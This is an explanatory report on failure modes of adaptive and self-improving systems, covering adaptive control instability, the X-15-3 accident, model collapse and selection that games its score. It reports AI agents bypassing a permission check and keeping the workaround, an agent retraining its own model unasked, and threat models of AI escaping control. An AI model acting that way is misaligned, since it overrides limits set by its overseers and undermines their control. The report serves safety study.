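# Risks and failure modes of artificial adaptive systems, and how to build threat models for them

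## Adaptive systems, threat models and what changes when software adapts

An artificial adaptive system is a machine or program whose later behaviour depends on changes it has made to itself in response to experience. One example is a spam filter that adjusts its word scores whenever a user marks a message as junk. A simple thermostat is not adaptive, because it always follows the same rule for responding to temperature. Engineers build adaptive systems when they cannot foresee the conditions of use, or when nobody knows how to write the desired behaviour as code. The drawback is that a system can change materially within months of passing its tests. Threat modelling, the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system and by what route, developed around software that changes only when a developer changes it.

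A change counts as adaptation only if it lasts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local improvement, where a system revises its work within one task and keeps nothing afterward, from persistent adaptation, where the change carries over to later tasks. A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake has made only a local improvement, because the chatbot itself hasn't changed. The paper's third category, recursive development, covers changes to the procedure that produces or accepts future changes.

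### Learning, evolving and self-organising systems

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell says a system learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) uses that definition for software that reconfigures itself while running. A system can meet the definition while getting worse at everything the measure leaves out. A current example of a learning system is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor releases a version to users and turns billions of tokens of interaction into reward signals. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and releases the result if it passes the company's tests. A new version can appear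 every five hours.

An evolving system produces variants of itself, scores them, and builds the next round from those that did well. Selection means keeping some variants and discarding others, and the fitness signal is the score, reward or survival test that determines which are kept. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a coding agent that modifies its own program and keeps an archive of the variants. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also use a language model to search through programs, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites them for discovering new mathematical constructions and algorithms. In these two systems, the pool of candidate programs evolves, while the model proposing them can stay the same.

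In a self-organising system, order arises from local interactions without a central plan. Gheibi and colleagues describe relatively simple elements that apply local rules to adjust how they interact. For example, each base station in a mobile network could set its own transmission power based on the interference it measures nearby. The stations would then divide the territory between them without a controller computing the division.

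These processes combine easily. Composer learns, and the tests that determine whether a new version replaces the old one are a form of selection. A group of agents might each learn from their own tasks, copy the highest-scoring skills into a shared library, and gradually divide the work in a way that nobody assigned.

### The adaptation loop

All of these systems repeat a cycle of acting, receiving feedback and changing. In its simplest form:

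**next state = f(current state, experience, feedback)**, or sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, eₜ, rₜ)

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for agents built on language models. The state is everything that can change and that affects later behaviour: the underlying models, their prompts and memories, the available tools, and the architecture that decides which component acts when. Experience is the sequence of observations and actions during a task. Feedback may be a number or a written comment, and it can come from outside or from the system's own confidence in its answer. The function f is the update rule. Designers want the f that yields the greatest total usefulness over a series of tasks, but f updates the system using the feedback, which may be a poor measure of usefulness.

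*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) divides f into three steps, with separate mechanisms to propose candidate changes, select one (or none), and commit the choice to the state. Selection uses an estimate of how useful the change is and a separate check that the system has authority to make it. The separation matters because a change that worked once has proved useful but may still be unsafe to reuse elsewhere.

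The three kinds of system fill in the formula differently. In a learning system, the state is typically a set of weights θ, and f is a training step: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α·g(θₜ, eₜ, rₜ), where g uses the feedback to set the direction of change and α sets the step size. In an evolving system, the state is a population, and f copies its members with variation and removes the low scorers. In a self-organising system, each part has its own small rule, and its experience includes its neighbours' behaviour. Nobody writes f for the whole system; it results from all the small rules running together. Engineers of self-adaptive software often put f in a separate component, the managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system that performs the software's main task.

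In the special case behind most talk of self-improving AI, f is itself part of the state. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call f the improver, number its versions along with the rest of the system, and list it among the things an update may alter. Splitting the state into the improver and everything else, x, gives:

(xₜ₊₁, fₜ₊₁) = fₜ(xₜ, fₜ, eₜ, rₜ)

An assessor can study a fixed f once and reason about the states it could lead to. If f can change, a conclusion about the current rule covers only one step, and the assessor needs a further argument that the next rule will share the property. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, requires such an argument before each change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved the rewrite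 beneficial. The design requires complete self-knowledge, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. Working systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use test scores instead of proofs, which makes them possible to build but removes the guarantee that each rewrite is beneficial.

### What ordinary software assurance takes for granted

Assurance is the work of justifying the belief that a system's risks are acceptable. As engineers ordinarily practise it, assurance depends on four assumptions: that a written specification defines what the system should do, that the components stay fixed after testing, that someone can list the interfaces through which data and commands enter, and that an investigator can trace a failure to a part or a line of code.

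Learning undermines the specification first. To certify an aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects its designer to be able to derive each low-level requirement from a higher one and explain the link. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that machine learning breaks those links because the lowest-level requirement is the trained network itself, whose thousands of weights don't correspond to any written requirement. In an evolving system, the fitness signal replaces the specification, so anything that scores well is accepted.

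Training has this effect even if the system never changes again. The second assumption fails only if the system keeps adapting in service, and the FAA's main distinction is between AI that does and AI that doesn't. "Learned" AI is static once in use, so the developer can put each new version through assurance. "Learning" AI keeps changing in operation. Nobody can qualify every version, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic. An evolving system raises the same difficulty if selection continues after release. In a self-organising system, however, every component may stay exactly as tested while the arrangement among them changes.

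The list of interfaces goes out of date too. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* notes that traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas a language model takes conversation and instruction through the same channel. Any document an agent reads is therefore a possible source of commands. An agent that adds a tool, or writes a note that it will later read back, creates a new interface after the analysis is done. When agents interact, one agent's output is another's input, and these connections appear and disappear as the agents work. In systems that evolve, a variant may come to rely on a connection that its designers did not know was open.

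Faults are hardest to trace in self-organising systems, where the whole can fail even when each part follows its rule correctly, so there may be no defective part to find. Failure mode and effects analysis is a standard method that examines how each part of a design could fail. The FAA doubts how well it will work for learned systems, because their anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable at all. An investigator can at least read the lines of evolved code, but no one wrote them for a reason, and the useful record may be the variant's ancestry.

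None of these assumptions described ordinary software perfectly. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that real specifications are incomplete and keep changing, whatever doctrine requires. Frequent releases already strain Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. An evaluation takes months, so if a product is updated weekly or daily, the evaluated build is long out of date by the time the certificate is issued (*SoK*, 2026). But a conventional release begins with a developer's decision, which leaves a record and provides an occasion to retest, while an adaptive system can change without either.

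### Failure modes, hazards and threat models

A failure mode is a specific way a system can stop doing what it should. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places failure modes in the middle of a causal chain. In this chain, risk factors (conditions that make a failure more likely) act through some mechanism to produce the failure mode, which then has consequences. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough.

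An example from Gong and colleagues shows how these terms relate. A coding agent runs into a permission check, finds a way around it, finishes the task, and receives a high score. It then stores the workaround as a reusable skill. The risk factor is a score that counts finished tasks and ignores permission violations, and the failure mode is keeping and reusing an unsafe shortcut. The hazard is the resulting state, in which the agent has a skill for bypassing permission checks on systems it can reach. That state may do no damage for weeks, but if a later task involves a live customer database, the loss might be deleted records. Gong and colleagues compare this agent with one that bypasses the check in the same way but does not store the workaround, and so does not carry the hazard into later tasks.

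Computer security and AI safety researchers use the term "threat model" differently. In computer security, a threat model starts with an adversary and specifies what access that adversary has and what they want. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) typically assumes an adversary who tries to corrupt a system along one of several paths, such as its sensors, incoming data or tools. AI safety researchers use the term more broadly, for a causal path to harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which concerns the detection of AI systems that have escaped control, one threat model is a system that acquires outside resources without authorisation, so the danger comes from the system itself. The paper also argues that a threat model should be specific to a deployment, since the same logistics model poses different risks in a defence ministry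 and in a hospital supply chain.

Adaptive systems need a threat model in the wider sense, a structured account of what could go wrong, by what route, from what cause and with what harm. No attacker was involved when the agent bypassed permissions, and none is involved in misevolution, which is harmful change that arises from an agent's own routine self-improvement. Microsoft's guidance has also widened, keeping the traditional questions about adversaries and adding accidental failures such as users' overreliance on wrong answers. The security questions still matter, because an attacker who reaches a system's memory or feedback may plant a change that outlasts the attack. Whether malicious or accidental, a harmful change has to enter the adaptation loop through the experience, the feedback, the existing state or the update rule.

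### How far AI systems adapt in 2026

Most deployed language models do not learn from their users in the strict sense of updating their weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it, deploy it, and leave the weights unchanged until the next release. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues also described weights as typically fixed after deployment.

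The changes occur in the material around the weights. Agents now store memories of earlier sessions, accumulate skills, redefine their tools and turn successful runs into standing workflows. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls this the faster half of continual learning and says it came first because such changes need comparatively few resources, people can inspect and reverse them, and a person can approve each one. Routine weight updates require much more trust. An operator can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, but the Oxford initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

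Repeated retraining narrows the gap between the two. Each version of Composer is tested before release and stays fixed while people use it, which makes it "learned" AI in the FAA's terms. Retraining brought modest gains in a comparison on live traffic, where the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the whole cycle, including testing, takes about five hours, so any assurance process that takes longer will finish after the version it assessed has been replaced.

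Research systems go further and edit their own code or weights. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes HyperAgents, in which even the agent that proposes modifications can be modified. In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and graded answers, and let it run itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model traced some of its failures on mathematics problems to an internal direction associated with answers that ran out of space, and weakened that direction. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems the model had not seen. The model repaired a fairly specific fault, although *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) notes that the performance of self-repaired models improves with size.

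Self-modification can also happen without anyone asking for it. In controlled experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future instances of the agent. The agent's instructions never mentioned training. The experimenters had given it access to the weights, so the experiments are evidence of what an agent may do under such conditions, but little evidence of how often those conditions occur.

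### What surveys say about recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that gains in an AI system make it better at producing further gains. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a still better one. *ReSI* (2026) repeats the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between a system that modifies itself, one that improves under a fixed algorithm, and one in which each version is better than the last at improving its successors. Only the third is recursive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop could run through a research organisation of people, AI agents and automated tests, rather than a single program rewriting itself. It adds that more AI involvement in research does not by itself prove that such a loop exists.

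Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that recursive self-improvement has become practical enough for AI companies to start pursuing it, and argues that no clear framework exists for thinking about the likely outcomes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, usually with people auditing the results. Few systems run the whole improvement cycle without human review, and even fewer also rewrite their own definition of "better".

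There is little evidence that self-improving systems get better at the process of improvement itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty per cent tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, but only 22% audited two or more reruns of the whole loop, so most of the results could still be due to a lucky run. Twenty-six studies claimed that the improvement procedure had itself improved, but only four checked this directly with a swap test, which gives the earlier and later procedures the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. Without a common starting system, the later procedure may look better only because it inherited a better system to work on.

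In HyperAgents, a system designed rewards for a four-legged robot in simulation. It scored 0.372 when its improver could change and 0.213 when the improver stayed fixed, with five runs of each. This is decent evidence that letting the improver change helped over a full run, but by the census's standard it does not establish that the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same starting point.

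Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, similarly conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says it is unclear how effective these loops are for frontier AI research. All of this describes published work. Outsiders see only what frontier companies release about their practice, and probably know least about the most advanced loops.

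## Feedback loops that become unstable

An adaptation loop can fail even when every component works as designed, if it corrects too strongly, too late or from a wrong model. Suppose someone in a shower with long pipes feels cold water and turns the tap towards hot. Nothing changes for a few seconds, so they turn it further, and then the water scalds them. They turn it back just as far, and the water runs cold again. The tap and pipes work, and the person judges the temperature correctly every time, but each correction is too large given the delay.

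Control engineers call the strength of a correction the gain. A controller that responds to an error e with a correction K·e has a gain of K. An adaptive controller changes K while it runs, so K is part of the adaptation loop's state and the error is part of that loop's feedback.

### How the X-15-3 set its own gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968, at altitudes of up to 354,200 feet. The tail surfaces have little effect in the thin air at that height, but they quickly become effective again as the plane descends. A fixed gain that suits thin air may therefore be too high at lower altitudes. To address this, the third aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its gain without measuring the air.

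NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 controller adjusted its gain. The pilot's command went through a simple model of how the aircraft should respond. The controller compared the model's rate of rotation with the real one, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. It kept raising the gain until the aircraft began to tremble at the verge of instability, then held the trembling below a preset size. Engineers call a self-sustaining oscillation like this a limit cycle, and the MH-96 used a very small one to gauge how much gain the aircraft could tolerate. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes the system as working at the cusp of instability by design.

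Stability depends on the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the tail surfaces. Near the top of a flight the surfaces had almost no effect, so the MH-96 drove its gain to the maximum. On the way down, the gain had to fall as fast as the surfaces regained their effect. It often fell late, because play in the mechanical linkages hid the first signs of oscillation.

The gain changer could also respond to electrical noise and sharp stick movements as if they were instability, lowering the gain when the aircraft needed it high. In one instance, noise lowered the gain so far that the pilot stopped using the automatic system and fired the thrusters by hand. Large commands could instead saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the gain changer monitored, so the gain rose past the safe value. The oscillation then grew until the control surfaces were moving at their maximum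 rate of 26 degrees per second and lagged behind their commands, a delay that can cause corrections to amplify an oscillation instead of damping it.

Even so, the MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch corrections were using the tail surfaces' full range of movement.

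### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. In the timeline from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07, at 45,000 feet, and one minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc. The probe had already flown without trouble at lower altitudes. According to NASA (2015), its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage part that arced in thin air, and the probe's designers did not know the part was there.

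The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and the instruments. Adams switched his main attitude display to a mode for precise pointing, then began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre. He banked further than intended, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which automatically calm the aircraft's swings.

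Just after the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick. His inputs suggest that he was reading the display as if it were in its normal mode. Ground control told him at 10:33:25 that he was in "real good shape", and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

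After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle and drove the tail surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at full speed. The aircraft was falling into denser air. It started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams was killed.

### What the investigators blamed

The official accident board concluded that Adams had lost control through distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Others have long held that the adaptive controller was central to the accident. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They had no flight recordings, so they worked from the radio transcript. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand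 control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun and dived, and its adaptive gains went into a limit cycle.

Dydek and colleagues concluded that the gains could not compensate for such a large change in the aircraft, and that with a modern adaptive controller it would have completed every flight of the programme safely. These are strong conclusions to draw from this simulation, because the 80% loss was an assumption and the simulated aircraft did not rock its wings too far or recover from the spin, whereas the real one did both. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more cautious in their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, which examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

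*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a new NASA review, aimed to determine how the aircraft's systems had failed and how they had interacted with the people involved. It attributes the accident to a much wider range of causes than the 2008 simulation did.

| | Dydek and colleagues | Barshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Its gains were inadequate for the changed aircraft, and its limit cycle prevented recovery | It had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and the oscillation destroyed the aircraft |
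| Actuators | A sudden loss of effectiveness on one side started the loss of control | No separate actuator fault appears among the causes |
| Displays | The simulation left them out | One critical instrument had two modes, and the pilot had no reliable backup at high altitude |
| Pilot | A simple path-following controller stood in for him | He probably misread the display and forgot to disengage the MH-96, under an extremely high workload |

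Barshi and colleagues also blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of the probe, and ground control for not aborting the mission despite clear signs of trouble. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted.

The 2014 work has the better evidence because it draws on reconstructed flight data. On that evidence, the MH-96 destroyed an aircraft that had already come out of its spin, though it did not start the accident. Engineers knew about the limit cycle and, as NASA puts it, considered it benign within its own subsystem. It became deadly in combination with other failures. The later section on hazard analysis covers methods for finding such combinations.

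Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, doubts that designers who relied only on simulation would have found the oscillation. His team used describing functions, an older technique that approximates a nonlinear part, such as a control surface moving at its maximum speed, with a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. An engineer can then calculate whether an oscillation of some size would sustain itself, without having to find a test flight that triggers it.

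### Rohrs's counterexample

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had designed adaptive controllers with such proofs, but Charles Rohrs, then a researcher at MIT, showed that the proofs might guarantee little on a real machine. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) contains the full argument.

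The controllers in question try to make a system, called the plant, behave like a chosen reference model. The control input is u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the command and y is the measured output. The error e is the gap between the output and the reference model's output. Each gain then changes in proportion to the error and to the signal it multiplies:

dk_r/dt = −r·e and dk_y/dt = −y·e

If the plant has the structure the designer assumed, the proofs guarantee that this works. Rohrs and colleagues assumed a plant with a simple lag, 2/(s+1) in the notation engineers use for a system's response at different frequencies. The simulated plant had an extra, faster part:

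**2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)**

The extra part can make the system unstable, even though it is heavily damped and looks harmless. Every physical system has something like it, such as a bending structure or a slow actuator. At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the combined delays invert the plant's response, so a correction at that frequency adds to the error. The system went unstable when the command contained an oscillation at that frequency, but it settled when the command contained a slightly larger oscillation at 8.0 radians per second.

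A designer can keep bad frequencies out of the commands but not out of the disturbances. In another run, the command was constant, and a small disturbance entered the output at a frequency of 8.0, which had seemed safe. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

The gain k_y drifts because the ripple appears in both y and e, and the rule for k_y adds up their product over time. Two sine waves of the same frequency, with amplitudes c and a and a phase difference φ, have a product that averages ½·a·c·cos φ, so the gain moves by roughly that amount per unit of time. No gain can remove the ripple from e, so the rule keeps changing k_y.

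In this example, matching the reference model requires a k_y of about −1, and with fixed gains the loop stays stable until k_y reaches about −17. The gain therefore has to drift a long way before the loop fails, and the system looks healthy for most of that time, so a test could easily end before the failure appears. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time.

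In a 1983 version of the paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the 1985 version, they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published, applied to plants with unmodelled dynamics.

### How control engineers replied

In a reply printed directly after the 1985 paper, the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström agreed that the instability was real but attributed it to uninformative data. A constant command can determine only one parameter. The controller was adjusting two, so a line of combinations fitted equally well, and disturbances could move the gains along that line. His remedy was a command that varies enough, and slowly enough, to determine both gains. If no such command is available, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting while the data are poor. Åström called this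 the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer commands help but said they do not solve the problem. The oscillating commands that had destabilised their system passed the usual test of richness. They recommended "safety nets", such as switching to a backup controller already known to be stable.

Other replies changed the update rule. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) treats the drift as a form of windup, in which a controller accumulates an error without limit, and describes correction terms that counteract it. A stricter fix, projection, confines the gain to a fixed range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for any command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's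 example.

The range has to include the gain the plant needs but be narrow enough that the loop is still stable at its edge. Rohrs's example leaves plenty of room, because the controller needs a gain of about 1 and the loop becomes unstable at about 17. If a plant has slower hidden dynamics, the loop may become unstable at a gain lower than the plant needs, and then no range works. The designer therefore still has to know something about the dynamics the model leaves out. The theorem also guarantees only that the error stays bounded, so the error can still be large.

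Engineers now use adaptive control more cautiously, as in NASA's Space Launch System rocket. The rocket has a conventional fixed-gain controller with an added adaptive component, which raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and lowers it when it detects unwanted frequencies. NASA describes the algorithm as deliberately simple, with direct ties to classical stability margins. In 2013, NASA tested it on more than 100 trajectories in an F/A-18 jet.

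### Models that change the data they learn from

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares dynamics missing from a controller's model to data missing from a learning system's training set. When developers keep retraining a model that is in use, the missing factor is often the model's own influence on the new data.

Take an app that forecasts the delay on a road, where drivers choose their route by the forecast. Each evening the developers retrain the app, and it learns to predict the delay it saw that day. If x(k) is the forecast in round k, a simple version of the loop is:

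**x(k+1) = a + b·x(k)**

Here b measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The loop has an equilibrium at x* = a/(1 − b), where the forecast comes true. Subtracting x* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by b, so after k rounds the distance is bᵏ times its initial value.

Ten rounds shrink the distance from equilibrium to about 0.001 of its starting value when b = 0.5, but multiply it by about 6.2 when b = −1.2. In the second case, if a is 22 minutes, the equilibrium is 10 minutes. A forecast of 11 minutes deters so many drivers that the delay is only 8.8. The next day's forecast of 8.8 brings them back, and the delay rises to 11.4. After ten rounds the forecast is about 16.2 minutes, even though each retrained model has correctly learned what happened the day before. The swings grow until the delay reaches zero, since it cannot be negative.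 The road then alternates between no delay and a 22-minute delay, which is a limit cycle like the one in the X-15-3.

A weaker correction can restore stability. If each retraining moves the forecast only halfway towards the observed delay, the distance from equilibrium shrinks tenfold every round. But if the developers learn the gap between forecast and delay a day late, and each evening shift the current forecast by half of the previous day's gap, the forecast swings around the equilibrium. The swings grow by about 5% a round, so late data can make an otherwise safe correction unstable.

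*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, extends this reasoning to models with many parameters. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. At each round, the developers choose the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the data that the previous parameters produced. Whether this settles down depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the distribution of the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters.
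- Strong convexity, γ, is the least steepness with which the loss curves upward around its minimum. A high γ means that the data pin the parameters down firmly.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between two sets of parameters by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining converges if **ε < γ/β**. For the traffic app, with half the squared error as its loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is |b|. The condition therefore holds when b is between −1 and 1, which matches the direct calculation.

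The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some loops that violate it still converge. It is also hard to apply to neural networks, whose loss is generally not strongly convex in the weights. Even when a loop converges, the result may not be good. The final model is the best fit to the data it brings about, but another model might bring about better data. For example, a lender that wrongly turns down a group of applicants never sees them repay, so it may never discover the mistake by retraining on its own loan records.

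Cursor's Composer learns from interactions that its previous version helped to shape, which creates a loop of this kind. Testing each version before release can catch a sudden decline, but a slow drift might pass every test, as the drift in Rohrs's simulation could have.

### Model collapse

A generative model can also learn from its own output or that of its predecessors. The resulting degradation, called model collapse, usually begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the real data mentions a rare disease, and a perfect model of the data generates 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those sentences cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can its successors. Small errors accumulate, as in Rohrs's drift, because the data no longer contain the information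 that would correct them, and the model degrades without any overshoot.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the effect in 2023 and published their experiments in *Nature* the following year. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original data in every round made the degradation much milder. The models were tiny by current standards, and in the harsher version of the experiment the researchers discarded all the real data after the first round, which a developer would have little reason to do.

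Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues based their 2024 reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, on that objection. They compared what happens when each round's new data replaces the old data and when it is added to the old data. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error if the data accumulates. Their experiments with language, image and molecule models showed the same contrast.

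Accumulating data takes more computing each round, because each model trains on a larger dataset. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Joshua Kazdan and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance still declined, but slowly and without the explosive failure that replacement caused. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, reports a more pessimistic result for a regression setting, in which a synthetic share as small as one in a thousand can stop larger training sets from improving the model.

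These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gerstgrasser's team asked whether errors grow from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob's asked whether extra data still help. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding all real data. Keeping the real data seems to prevent runaway collapse. It gives less assurance about rare cases, because the average error can stay low while a model gets worse at something that makes up a thousandth of the data.

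Developers can also filter synthetic data before training on it. Bingji Yi and colleagues showed in 2025, again for linear regression, that an outside verifier (a person or a better model) can prevent collapse and even improve the model for a while. But over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

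## Selection that exploits the way success is measured

An evolving system can exploit mistakes in its fitness signal without any variant intending to, just as a model trained on filtered data can repeat its verifier's mistakes. A search that keeps the best-scoring variants keeps some because they are good and others because the score overrates them, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

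### Why the winner is overrated

In the cycle of generating, scoring, keeping and repeating, the error enters at the scoring step, because any practical score comes from a limited test, a simulation or somebody's opinion:

**score = true quality + error**

The search then ranks candidates by score, which is the sum of quality and error. Suppose the two are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10 candidates scores about 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.2, on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each supplies half of the winning score, and the winner's true quality is only about 1.1.

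A larger search finds better candidates, but their scores overstate their quality by more. The highest score among 1,000 candidates is about 4.6, but that candidate's true quality is about 2.3. If the scores had no error, the selected candidate would have a quality of 3.2.

If the error is luck, a second test reveals it, and the winner from the group of 10 will average 1.1 when retested. But if the error comes from a loophole in the score, the candidate gets the same inflated result every time, and its descendants inherit the behavior that exploits the loophole. Later rounds then start from a population in which that behavior is common.

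Loopholes can also produce much larger errors than a normal distribution would. A normally distributed error exceeds five standard deviations only about once in 3.5 million candidates. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common, and a single one can outweigh everything else. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 happens to contain a trick that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality:

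| Candidates searched | Winner's true quality, normal errors only | Winner's true quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The trick rarely turns up among 10 candidates, but among 1,000 it turns up 63% of the time, and then it nearly always wins. The larger search therefore delivers a slightly worse design than the search of 10, with an average score of about 8.3. If errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the winner's average quality eventually falls towards that of a random candidate as the search grows.

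### Cases from digital evolution

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected stories for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes. Because they chose the stories for being surprising, the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. It is most useful for learning how to inspect evolved designs, since each researcher had to work out why a high score was wrong.

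Sometimes researchers could spot the exploit just by watching the result. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they grew tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. Another researcher, Krcah, bred creatures to jump. He first measured how high their centre of gravity rose, which occasionally favoured tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Scores improved nearly tenfold, which looked like a breakthrough from the numbers alone, but the best creatures were long poles with heavy tops that exploited the new measure by toppling and swinging their feet into the air.

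In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious because the problem should have been hard. The winning programs applied so much force that its value overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

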